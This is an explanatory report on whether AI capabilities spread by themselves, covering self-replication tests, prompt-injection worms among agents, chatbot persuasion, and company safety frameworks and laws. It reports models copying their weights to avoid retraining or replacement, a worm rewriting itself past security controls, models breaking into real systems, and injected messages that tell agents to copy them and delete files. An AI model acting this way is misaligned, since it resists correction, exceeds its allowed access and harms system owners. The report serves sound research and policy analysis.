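The UK AI Security Institute found no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as success on its capability tests rose from 5 to 60 percent. This is the best evidence that models can become more capable of self-replication without becoming more inclined to attempt it. But the institute tested only some situations, and models have tried to replicate themselves in situations that other researchers set up.

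The Palisade paper summarizes several of these studies. In one 2024 study, Greenblatt, Denison and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents that said its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When it had an opportunity, the model tried to copy its own weights out of its developer's control (self-exfiltration) in 35 to 80 percent of trials, versus 0.5 percent in a comparison group. In another 2024 study, Meinke, Schoen and colleagues found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that a new model would replace them.

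These results show that a model can choose to copy itself when it has a reason to. They don't show how often such a reason would come up in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the situations to provoke the behaviour. These tests also give the model an easy way to copy its weights. Outside a test, the model would have to get past a real developer's security, which would be much harder, and then find somewhere to run.

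Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested agents in a more ordinary setting, giving them control over a group of computers and putting them under operational pressure. More than half of the models attempted to replicate. This result is harder to interpret, because starting extra copies can be a sensible way to handle a heavy workload. A company could still lose track of copies that an agent started for a harmless reason, so the motive may matter less than whether anybody knows where the copies are.

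In an Anthropic study from August 2026, agents deployed self-replicating malware against one another. Such malware does not have to contain a model, so the study is more relevant to whether agents will use code that spreads than to whether they can copy themselves.

Agents also do things nobody asked for while carrying out a task. Guan and colleagues did not tell their worm to modify itself, but it rewrote its own code several times, either after an attack had failed or to get past local security controls. They therefore placed the containment controls outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not reach them. A model that is not trying to escape might still get past a barrier that blocks its goal.

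Finding that a model never tries to copy itself helps a developer judge the risk that it will escape unprompted, but hardly helps them judge what a criminal could do with the same weights.

### Break-ins outside the laboratory

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during tests. The news site Common Dreams reported that an OpenAI model had autonomously broken into two outside companies and that three Anthropic models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations. The incidents did not involve self-replication.

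Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains how the Anthropic incidents happened. The company told its Claude models that they were in a simulated environment without internet access. A misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the environment connected to the internet, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic was testing the models without the extra safeguards it adds to public versions. In OpenAI's case, the model had exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet.

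The July incidents weaken the common objection that models in laboratory tests succeed only against flaws that researchers planted, because the organizations involved had not prepared their systems for a test. If the same misunderstanding had occurred during a test of a self-copying agent, the agent could have spread to systems outside the test. Guan and colleagues used several independent layers of containment and monitored them continuously, which seems a reasonable minimum for such work.

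### The missing measurement

The experiments measured how often an attempt succeeds, but R also depends on how many attempts a copy can make before somebody removes it and how many suitable targets it can find. None of the experiments measured R on a real, defended network.

When Qwen3.5-122B had to launch its successor itself, it succeeded in 6 percent of its attempts. At that rate, a copy would need about 17 attempts to produce one new copy on average, which would bring R up to 1. At 33 percent, it would need about three. The Palisade team reports that each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes. If failures took no longer, a copy could make 17 attempts in less than a day, provided that it could find 17 suitable servers, which nobody has tested.

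The time until removal can matter just as much. Suppose the number of copies of a replicator on household devices doubled every three days when nobody removed any. In the simple epidemic model of Kermack and McKendrick, R would exceed 1 if devices stayed infected for more than about 4.3 days on average. R would be about 2.3 at ten days and about 0.5 at two days. The same software could therefore spread widely among neglected television boxes but die out in a company that cleans its machines within two days.

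Ten days is also the median time businesses took to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant that the Palisade team cites. But that figure covers many kinds of attacks. A worm that moves 100 gigabytes of weights and runs GPUs at full power may be easier to notice, except at companies that move models every day.

In the Toronto experiment, nobody removed any copies during the seven days. Without removal, even a very poor worm will eventually reach every machine it can enter, so we can't tell from the figure of 20.4 machines whether R would be above or below 1 on a network with defenders. To find out, researchers would have to add well-protected machines to a closed network like this one, and defenders who look for the worm and remove it.

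## Do messages and persuasion spread by themselves?

Researchers have shown that some messages spread by themselves between AI agents, in simulations and on a live company network. The evidence that AI persuasion spreads this way among people is much weaker. AI systems can change the minds of the people they talk to, but nobody has shown that those people go on to persuade others in growing numbers.

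### Instructions that agents copy

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, so it can mistake a sentence in an email for an instruction. Security researchers call an attack that exploits this weakness prompt injection. If the injected text makes an agent leak its user's data, the harm is bounded. It becomes self-propagating only if the agent also passes the text on. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) uses a similar test, which requires the malicious text to persist from one session to the next, get into something new that the agent produces, and infect someone else's assistant.

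In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built an early example called Morris II. It targets email assistants that store incoming mail and look up relevant messages when they write a new one. If an assistant looks up a hostile email, it makes the model copy the hostile text into its draft, along with private data about the user. The recipient's assistant then stores the new email.

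Cohen and colleagues tested the worm in the laboratory on the emails of 20 employees of Enron, a defunct energy company. When the assistant consulted 20 emails at a time, the worm succeeded in about 20 percent of replies. They conclude that it would reach a new user about once every five emails. This is a success rate per email, not a reproduction number (R). If only one recipient in 100 had a vulnerable assistant, an infected user would have to send about 500 emails to cause one new case on average.

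The worm also survived repeated copying. When an assistant retrieved the worm, the worm reproduced itself and its payload more than 90 percent of the time until the 11th hop. By the 20th hop, the rate had fallen to between 40 and 80 percent, depending on how many emails the assistant consulted.

Copying also makes the worm easy to detect, because an infected draft closely resembles one of the emails the assistant has just read. Cohen and colleagues trained a simple filter to look for this resemblance. It caught every worm in the main test and wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of ordinary emails. The filter would probably do worse against a message that agents reword.

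### An outbreak among a million simulated agents

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated agents that chat in random pairs and show each other images. An image altered too subtly for people to notice made agents produce harmful text and show the image to other agents.

In each round half of the agents ask questions and half answer, and only an agent that asks can infect its partner. Let β be the chance that it does so, and γ the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round. An infected agent asks questions half of the time and stays infected for 1/γ rounds on average, so at the start of an outbreak:

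R = β / 2γ

The outbreak dies out if β is at most 2γ (R ≤ 1). Otherwise the infected share settles at 1 − 2γ/β. If β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, R is 4 and the share settles at 75 percent of agents. Raising γ to 0.4 in this example ends the outbreak.

A larger population gives little protection. If every contact causes an infection and no agent recovers, the image needs only about 14 more rounds to infect a billion agents than to infect a million. In the largest simulation, it infected almost all of a million agents within 32 rounds. That run used a single image, as the paper's title says, but the researchers started it in 1,024 agents to save computing time. If every contact caused an infection and no agent recovered, starting with one agent would have added about 14 rounds.

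The other simplifications matter more. All the agents in that run used the same small model, the researchers tailored the image to that model, and every conversation involved an image. When they tried to start an outbreak with a text instruction instead, they infected no agents.

Agents recovered when newer images pushed the harmful one out of their memory. The outbreak typically took about 23 rounds to reach 90 percent of agents when they stored two images, compared with 17 when they stored ten. Gu and colleagues left open how to design a practical defence.

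### Ideas that agents persuade each other to adopt

By 2026, a message could spread between agents as text alone. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, used a language model to write many variants of a message and kept those that spread best.

In the first experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project, and one was given an idea to spread. Devotion to whales spread easily. The idea that AI should dominate people spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. In most of these runs, the first agent could message all the others directly. When it could reach only one, which then had to persuade the rest, far fewer agents adopted the idea, so much of the apparent spread came from one agent messaging the other five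 directly.

A second experiment tested longer chains. Agents met in pairs and lost their memory after each conversation, so an idea could survive only in files they chose to write. Some ideas lasted ten hops, but others changed along the way. One message about American dominance turned into a remark about the type of computer the agents ran on. It kept spreading after losing its original point, so a count of infected agents could greatly overstate the harm.

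The most stable messages contained instructions to copy them word for word and to take some other action, such as leaving an advertisement for a cryptocurrency or deleting a user's files. Messages saved in the file that held an agent's standing instructions infected the next agent 55 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for messages saved elsewhere. At 55 percent, an infected agent that met two others would cause 1.1 new infections on average, just enough for the number of infections to grow.

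That rate applies only to susceptible agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune and Gemini 3.1 Pro was highly resistant, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Developers therefore can't assume that a more capable model will resist.

The simplest and most effective defence was a short warning about self-spreading ideas, added to an agent's standing instructions. It almost completely stopped infection, even when the researchers developed new messages to overcome it. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to delete the message. A company can add such a warning to every agent it runs, so it could protect them much faster than owners patched their computers against WannaCry.

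The messages also failed to spread on a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and unrelated posts diluted the messages. They spread moderately there only when the researchers combined them with a malicious program that rewrote an agent's instructions.

### Evidence from live networks

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes an attack on an internal platform where more than 100 agents acted on behalf of real people. Researchers sent one agent a message presented as a game. It reached all six agents in the test group, each of which disclosed private data and forwarded the message. The message then returned to the first agent and circulated for more than 12 minutes, until the agents reached limits on how many actions they could take.

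This is good evidence that a message can keep spreading on a working network without further help from the attacker. However, each agent forwarded the message to only one other, so R could not exceed 1, and the test showed a chain of infections but not exponential growth.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is a less controlled setting. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* cites a count of 506 prompt injection attacks in the network's first 72 hours. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, found that prompt injection made up 3.7 percent of attacks over nine days and social engineering, which relies on deception, 31.9 percent. None of these figures measures how many agents passed an attack on. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched Moltbook for successful spread and found several attempts but no clear success.

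The news site The Decoder reported that other agents copied and redistributed content that a research team had posted on Moltbook, and that the team got hundreds of agents to retrieve outside material. This result differs from the previous finding but is compatible with it. Hundreds of agents can read the same post, so a large response does not require copies to produce further copies.

Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Prompt*, did publish values of R for Moltbook. They tracked mentions of software tools and hacking techniques, and estimated R at between 1.26 and 3.53 with this formula:

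R = 1 / (1 − f)

Here f is the share of agents that mentioned a given type of capability. Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge that the formula gives a value above 1 if even one agent mentions that type. The value also depends heavily on which agents are in the denominator of f. The highest value, 3.53, falls to 1.39 if the denominator includes all agents on the platform instead of only those that mentioned some capability.

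They also concluded that R would stay above 1 in every category even if transmission fell by 70 percent. But they say R falls in proportion to transmission, which would bring the lowest value down from 1.26 to 0.38. Their figures instead match the formula's output for a smaller f, and that output can never be below 1. These estimates therefore cannot show that the mentions would be hard to suppress.

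Their test of timing is more useful. They shuffled the dates of the mentions to see what patterns chance alone would produce. Mentions of ordinary tools and of tools with both good and bad uses showed patterns unlikely to arise by chance, but mentions of risky techniques did not. Those patterns might still have arisen because people gave their agents similar instructions.

### AI persuasion, one conversation at a time

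A persuasive chatbot can do a lot of harm even if the people it persuades never persuade anyone else. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). That study compared AI with ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts.

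*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. The most persuasive setup moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of their effect remained. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 percent, and instructing it how to argue by up to 27 percent. Both methods worked by getting the model to use more information, and where they made it more persuasive they also made it less accurate.

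Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes in the participants' own opinions, but not whether participants repeated the arguments to friends or whether those friends changed their minds. The experiments therefore provide an estimate of the harm per conversation, but not of R.

Even a low R would increase the number of people persuaded. If each persuaded person persuades 0.1 others on average (R = 0.1), the formula for chains below the threshold gives a total about 11 percent higher than the number the chatbot persuaded directly. At R = 0.5, the total is twice the direct number. A developer could treat this as a multiplier on a bounded harm, as long as R stays well below 1.

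There are reasons to expect a low R. A chatbot persuades partly by answering objections and producing facts on demand. Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4o was about 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than through a written message. The people a chatbot persuades don't acquire its skills, so they may not be able to answer objections or produce facts when they repeat its conclusion, whereas each copy of a computer worm works as well as the original. If their new opinion fades within weeks, they also have less time to pass it on.

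However, people often trust their friends more than software. Someone persuaded by a chatbot can also send friends to it, and it would be just as persuasive with them.

### How ideas spread between people

Research on social media supports the expectation that most content has a low R. In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (2016), Goel and colleagues studied about a billion acts of sharing on Twitter and found that most posts spread very little. For the rest, they asked whether a post became popular through one large broadcast or by passing from person to person.

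One study calculated the average number of steps between pairs of people who had shared the same item. This average is about 2 if everybody copied a single account, and higher if the item travelled through long chains. It was usually low, even for very popular items, so popularity depended mostly on the size of the largest broadcast. However, some popular items spread through many generations of sharing.

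Suppose an account with a million followers posts a false story, all of them read it, and each reader leads to 0.2 further readers on average. The story reaches 1.25 million people, and 80 percent of them get it directly from the original account. Removing the account's audience would prevent nearly all of the harm, even though people might call the story viral. By contrast, disconnecting the first machine infected by a worm would do little once the worm had spread to others.

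Sharing a story is easier than changing a belief. In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007), Centola and Macy modelled behaviours that people adopt only after several others have, such as joining a risky protest. One traveller can carry a disease to a new town, but one convert there may persuade nobody. Such behaviours spread best between groups with many overlapping ties.

The difference is greatest when believers are rare. Suppose each person hears from ten others at random. The table compares a belief that needs one source with a belief that needs two:

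| Share of people who already believe | Chance of hearing from at least one believer | Chance of hearing from at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 40% | 9% |
| 10% | 65% | 26% |
| 20% | 89% | 62% |

When the share of believers rises from 1 to 10 percent, a person's chance of hearing from at least two of them rises about sixtyfold. A belief that people adopt only after hearing it from at least two others may therefore fail to spread from a small start but spread quickly once it has enough supporters in one place. An estimate of R based on the first few converts would not show this.

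AI could help a belief reach the point where it spreads by itself by making one source look like several. In one of Microsoft Research's tests, an attacker created three fake agents that vouched for each other, and many of the agents they contacted gave up information. The victims were AI agents, so it is unclear how well this would work on people. If an attacker must supply fake supporters for each new group, the harm is still bounded. It would become self-propagating only if there were enough real converts to persuade others without the fakes.

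### Chatbot texts that users share

The closest reported case of chatbot-written text spreading through people comes from Adele Lopez's 2025 essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI*. It describes users, mostly of ChatGPT, who formed intense relationships with an AI character and then published short texts called "seeds". A seed was meant to bring out a similar character when another user gave it to a chatbot. Some users also moved characters to other companies' models, often apparently at the chatbot's suggestion.

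If a seed led a new user to publish another, and so on, the process would be self-propagating, with people and chatbots both doing part of the copying. But the evidence is anecdotal. Public posts show that people shared seeds, but not how many readers tried them or how many of those readers then published their own.

The texts' similarity doesn't prove that people copied them either. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that their self-spreading messages kept drifting towards the same themes, including consciousness, resonance and science fiction, whatever idea they were supposed to carry. So users who had never seen each other's posts could have received similar texts because they were using the same model. *Persona Parasitology*, a response to Lopez, asks what the comparison with parasites would predict, which is a better starting point than collecting more examples.

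### What would put persuasion in the same class as worms?

Messages that agents copy already count as self-propagating, like worms, although the evidence for sustained growth comes from simulations. Persuasion among people is better treated as a bounded harm with a multiplier of unknown size, unless a study finds that R is near or above 1.

To test whether persuasion spreads, a study could randomly assign people to discuss either a political issue or a neutral topic with a chatbot, then survey their friends who had not used it. If the first group's friends changed their opinions more, the effect must have passed through the participants. The effect on friends would probably be small. To detect a difference of one point on a 100-point scale, the study would need about 10,000 friends in each group, assuming that opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points. That is feasible, since Hackenburg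 and colleagues recruited nearly 77,000 people.

A difference among friends would show that people can pass persuasion on at least once. To show that it spreads like a worm, researchers would have to track it to friends of friends and beyond, and find that each person persuaded went on to persuade at least one more without help from the chatbot or a large broadcast.

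## How do AI safety frameworks and laws treat capabilities that spread?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each began with a threshold for models that can copy themselves, and later dropped it or gave it a smaller role. Their newer thresholds depend mainly on how severe a harm could be, whether or not it spreads. European and US state laws mention self-replication or loss of control, but leave companies to decide what level of ability is too dangerous. Only expert statements call for a ban on self-replication.

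### Anthropic's replication trigger

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of this kind (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic modelled the policy's "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs) on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. The policy named misuse and "autonomy and replication" as two sources of catastrophic risk. The second could make a model dangerous "even if no one deliberately intends to misuse" it.

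A model needed the protections of the third level, ASL-3, if it showed early signs in the laboratory that it could replicate by itself. The test was a set of tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it reached the threshold if it passed half of the tasks. This was a low bar, because a model that succeeds in only 7 percent of its attempts at a task has about an even chance of passing that task.

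Anthropic set the threshold low to get early warning. It did not expect a model at this level to escape, because the model would probably not get past even simple security, or survive for long if it did. Anthropic was more concerned about theft, and saw a small risk that later improvements would enable a stolen model to "survive and spread", so most of the required protections were against theft. Anthropic would pause training if the protections were not ready in time.

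Anthropic had only sketched ASL-4. One possible trigger was a model that could replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown in the real world indefinitely, although a focused human effort could still stop it. Anthropic suggested checking that such a model could not do harm faster than alarms could detect it. For ASL-3 models, it had already promised to fix newly discovered weaknesses promptly, for example within half the time in which a catastrophe could realistically occur. For a worm like WannaCry, which did most of its damage in seven hours, that would have meant a fix within three and a half hours. Few rules since then have tied the response to the speed of the harm.

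The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced the trigger with a checkpoint. If a model reached it, Anthropic would run more tests and speed up its work on stronger safeguards, but ASL-3 would no longer apply automatically. Anthropic said it had adopted the original trigger to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that these abilities, "at the levels we initially considered", did not require ASL-3.

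The checkpoint kept the two-to-eight-hour limit but tested general software engineering. Anthropic still worried that later systems might earn money and use it to run copies of themselves in "large-scale, hard-to-shut-down operations". But it created a new threshold only for the other danger it foresaw, AI systems that automate AI research.

By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) mentioned autonomous replication only in parentheses, as an example of an ability that "may warrant similar attention". When a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would aim to meet or nearly meet the ASL-3 security standard and would begin testing for "any additional risks".

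In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Anthropic (2026) explained that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. None of these reasons is specific to replication. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

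Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December. It has four thresholds:

- help with known chemical or biological weapons
- help with new ones
- misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings
- automated research in key fields.

Replication appears only in the list of past changes.

The danger that a model might escape now comes under misalignment. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" among eight ways a model could commit sabotage. It rates the overall risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible". The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, which comes closer to judging whether anyone can stop a harm partway. However, irreversible sabotage would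 generally mean sabotage that nobody notices, according to the July policy, while an outbreak can be irreversible even after everyone has noticed it.

The misalignment threshold also applies only to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. It does not cover a criminal who tells a model to spread from one stranger's computer to the next, a case much closer to the 2026 experiments. Anthropic's industry recommendations would cover that case once a model could automate AI research, because a developer would then have to argue that no user had become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by any means. But a model could become good at spreading well before it could replace Anthropic's researchers.

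### From a critical risk to a research topic at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) treated replication more strictly than Anthropic did. It had four levels of risk, and a model reached the highest, "critical", if it could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction. A model was also critical if it could copy its own weights out despite the security measures of the time, or do AI research entirely by itself. OpenAI would not develop a model further if its risk remained critical after safeguards.

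OpenAI reasoned that a model that had escaped or replicated would be very hard to control and might adapt to attempts to shut it down. This argument concerns whether anyone can stop the process, regardless of how much damage each copy does. OpenAI's threshold was higher than Anthropic's because a model had to be able to survive outside the laboratory, but the consequence of reaching it was more severe.

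The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved autonomous replication and adaptation to a list of "research categories", which OpenAI studies but sets no thresholds for. OpenAI said its account of how replication could cause severe harm was not yet mature enough. If it finds enough evidence in a periodic review, it can make replication a "tracked category", with thresholds and required safeguards.

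A tracked category must meet five criteria. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or no feasible measure could remedy it. The last criterion doesn't separate self-propagating harms from bounded ones, since a bomb's harm is instantaneous and an unstoppable epidemic's is irremediable. A replicator that doubled every few days might meet neither condition, but it could still do great harm if defenders failed to use the time they had.

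OpenAI's definition of the research category leaves another gap. It covers models that replicate on instruction or on their own, but only if they cause severe harm "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". In the Palisade and Toronto experiments, models spread by breaking into computers, an ability OpenAI would presumably treat as a cybersecurity risk. One part of its cybersecurity threshold requires attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". A model that spread only through neglected television boxes would not need to attack such targets, so it would reach the threshold only under the other part, which covers models that automate the discovery and use of "operationally relevant" flaws.

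Outside reactions to the change differed. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, strongly disliked it and thought replication was clearly mature enough to track, citing the UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench, published within days of the framework. Another commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, said the research categories seemed good. RepliBench partly supports both views, since the institute found no credible threat yet but saw rapid improvement. OpenAI's reason was defensible in April 2025 but is weaker now that several teams have built tests in which models install working copies on other machines.

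### Google DeepMind's autonomy level

The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, set "critical capability levels" in four areas, including autonomy. A model reached the autonomy level if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. This threshold came closer to measuring growth than Anthropic's laboratory tasks did, because a model that can pay for more copies can keep multiplying.

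The second version of Google DeepMind's framework, published in February 2025, replaced the autonomy level with levels for "instrumental reasoning". These are defined by whether a model understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, to undermine human control. The concern had moved from what a model could do with rented computers to whether it could get around the people supervising it. A model that copied itself on a criminal's instructions would not need to deceive anyone supervising it.

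The third version, in September 2025, added a level for harmful manipulation. It applies to models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as the likely result, whether or not those people then persuade others.

### Did the rules loosen as models improved?

Commentators have complained that companies relaxed their rules just as models were getting closer to them. The texts support this for self-replication:

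| Date | Framework | Role of self-replication | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1 | Early signs trigger ASL-3 | Stronger security, or a pause in training |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, beta version | Critical risk | No further development until the risk falls |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind, version 1 | Critical capability level | Security and deployment measures |
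| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2 | Possible later danger beyond a checkpoint | More tests and faster preparation |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 2 | No level of its own | None specific to replication |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | Research category | Further study |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3 | No threshold of its own | Discussion in Risk Reports |

Over roughly the same period, models' success rate on the UK AI Security Institute's replication tests rose from 5 to 60 percent. So by the time models could do much of what the replication thresholds described, all three companies had weakened or removed them.

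But restoring Anthropic's 2023 trigger would change little today. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 is highly capable at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours, so the model would almost certainly have met the trigger. That would have required ASL-3 protections, which Anthropic had already activated in May 2025 because of the risk from biological and chemical weapons. Losing the trigger sketched for ASL-4 matters more, because it would have required security strong enough to make theft prohibitively expensive even for states. No later version of the policy made real-world replication a threshold.

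*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the 2024 version, objected that the policy no longer dealt with self-exfiltration and had replaced "containment" with "security". This describes the change in wording fairly. Containment was supposed to keep a model in as well as keep thieves out, though the commentary concedes that the old containment rules did not really do this at ASL-3.

Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that it had replaced the example test tasks in its first policy, even though the policy's ambiguous wording could be read as requiring a formal update first. It considered the new tasks a better test of the same level of ability. That may be right, but outsiders could no longer check the models against the tasks in the published policy.

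In 2023 Anthropic defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In 2026 it used the term for the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A worm that did $300 billion in damage would have met the first definition but might not meet the second.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, concluded that it was better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it would not follow in practice. It also raised the concern that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already weakened their commitments on replication a year before the change.

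### Severity or spread?

The frameworks also cover biological, chemical, cyber and persuasive abilities, some of which could start a self-propagating harm.

| Ability | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Two thresholds | Two thresholds | One threshold, which also covers nuclear and radiological weapons |
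| Cyberattacks | None | Two thresholds | One threshold |
| Persuasion | None | Outside the framework | One threshold |
| Self-replication | Part of misalignment | Research category | No threshold of its own |

None of these thresholds depends on whether a harm spreads. Google DeepMind's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks refer to additional expected harm "at severe scale", so a worm and an equally harmful act of sabotage count the same under them.

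OpenAI comes closest to an exception. It puts biological and chemical weapons in one category but gives priority to biological tests, because biological threats are potentially more severe. The stricter of its two thresholds for this category refers to agents as dangerous as those in "Class A" of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. OpenAI explains that such an agent could kill millions because of its "high mortality" and "ease of transmission". But the CDC's top class also includes anthrax and botulinum toxin, which hardly spread between people. OpenAI therefore gives the ability to spread as part of its reason for the threshold but doesn't require it.

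Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is similar. It covers weapons that could have consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". The threshold in the February Risk Report was higher, at damage "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The policy doesn't distinguish between chemical and biological weapons, but a chemical agent harms only the people each release reaches, so an attacker would need an enormous number of releases to do as much harm as a pandemic. In practice, a very high severity threshold therefore mostly covers weapons that spread.

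A high threshold for harm could exclude even very damaging computer worms. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Halstead and Righetti put the damage from NotPetya at about $10 billion, and estimate that worst-case versions of the 2017 worms could have done about $100 billion. By these estimates, no worm so far has come close to OpenAI's financial threshold, and even a very bad one might fall short. A worm could still qualify if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, for instance by disabling hospitals.

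OpenAI also justifies its lower cyber threshold more by the number of attacks than by their spread. It worries that a model could automate existing kinds of attack and increase their volume, which would raise N in the formula for bounded harm. The higher threshold covers models that can find and use previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Such flaws could be used for espionage as well as to spread a worm.

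Anthropic's policy has listed thresholds by type since 2024 but has never included one for cyber operations. In 2025 Anthropic put cyber operations on a watch list instead, partly because the same abilities might help defenders. The 2026 versions of the policy have no such list. A company's thresholds are an incomplete guide to what it will release. Anthropic has been more cautious than its policy required, and had not publicly released its model Mythos without strong cyber safeguards when Halstead and Righetti wrote their 2026 report.

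In 2023, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as a risk, out of concern that a model could produce persuasive content at almost no cost. The highest risk level was the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company would instead handle it through rules for how its models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. This approach is reasonable if persuasion is a bounded harm, because the harm largely stops when OpenAI closes the account responsible. Anthropic left persuasion out of its 2025 commitments because it did not yet understand the ability well enough.

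### European law

The European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which Halstead and Righetti summarize as testing for such risks and mitigating them. The Act defines systemic risks as those that are specific to the most capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market and "can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

This wording describes spread through the value chain (the companies that supply, adapt and build on a model), which is different from self-propagation. If a model gives bad medical advice, a thousand apps built on it may give the same advice. The harm is still bounded, because somebody had to build each app and one patient's injury does not cause another's. A worm, by contrast, spreads between strangers' computers by itself, without a value chain.

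The Act comes closer to addressing spread in recital 110, part of the introductory text that helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties. The recital mentions the risks that models could copy themselves and that one event could set off a chain reaction affecting an entire city or field of activity. The Act doesn't use either risk to decide which models face extra duties. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, whatever the model can do.

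A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show they comply. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code lists self-replication as a possible source of loss of control. To identify further risks, companies consider whether a harm would arrive faster than people could respond, set off other harms or be hard to reverse. They also consider whether a few people or events could cause disproportionately large harm.

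Disproportion comes closest to distinguishing self-propagating from bounded harm, but a single large bomb is also disproportionate. Speed and irreversibility make many outbreaks dangerous, and a company that took them seriously would probably examine worms closely. But the Code does not set a level for any of these characteristics. Each company defines its own risk tiers and decides which are acceptable.

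### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This financial threshold is at least two hundred times lower than OpenAI's. NotPetya would probably have exceeded it, although much of the estimated cost was lost profit, which may not count as property damage.

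SB 53's limit applies to a "single incident", which matters for self-propagating harm. If a worm infects a million computers after one release, it would be natural to count all the losses as one incident. If a chatbot helps with 10,000 unrelated frauds that cost $200,000 each, the total is $2 billion, but no single fraud comes near the limit. SB 53 therefore gives more weight to an outbreak than to many separate acts with the same total losses. It gives the same weight to any other concentrated disaster, such as one act of sabotage at a power plant.

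The law covers only three kinds of conduct by a model: giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, and carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. An AI worm that plans its own attacks could qualify. It is less clear that a model would qualify if it only wrote the exploit for a worm that a person then built and released. Halstead and Righetti, however, consider the ability to write exploits the main bottleneck for worms.

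Harms that spread can grow substantially before a report is due. In California, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A replicator that doubled every three days would grow 32-fold in 15 days. The theft or escape of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer might not have to report a model that copied itself onto other people's servers until the model had hurt someone. The developer would have to report it sooner if the model had deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

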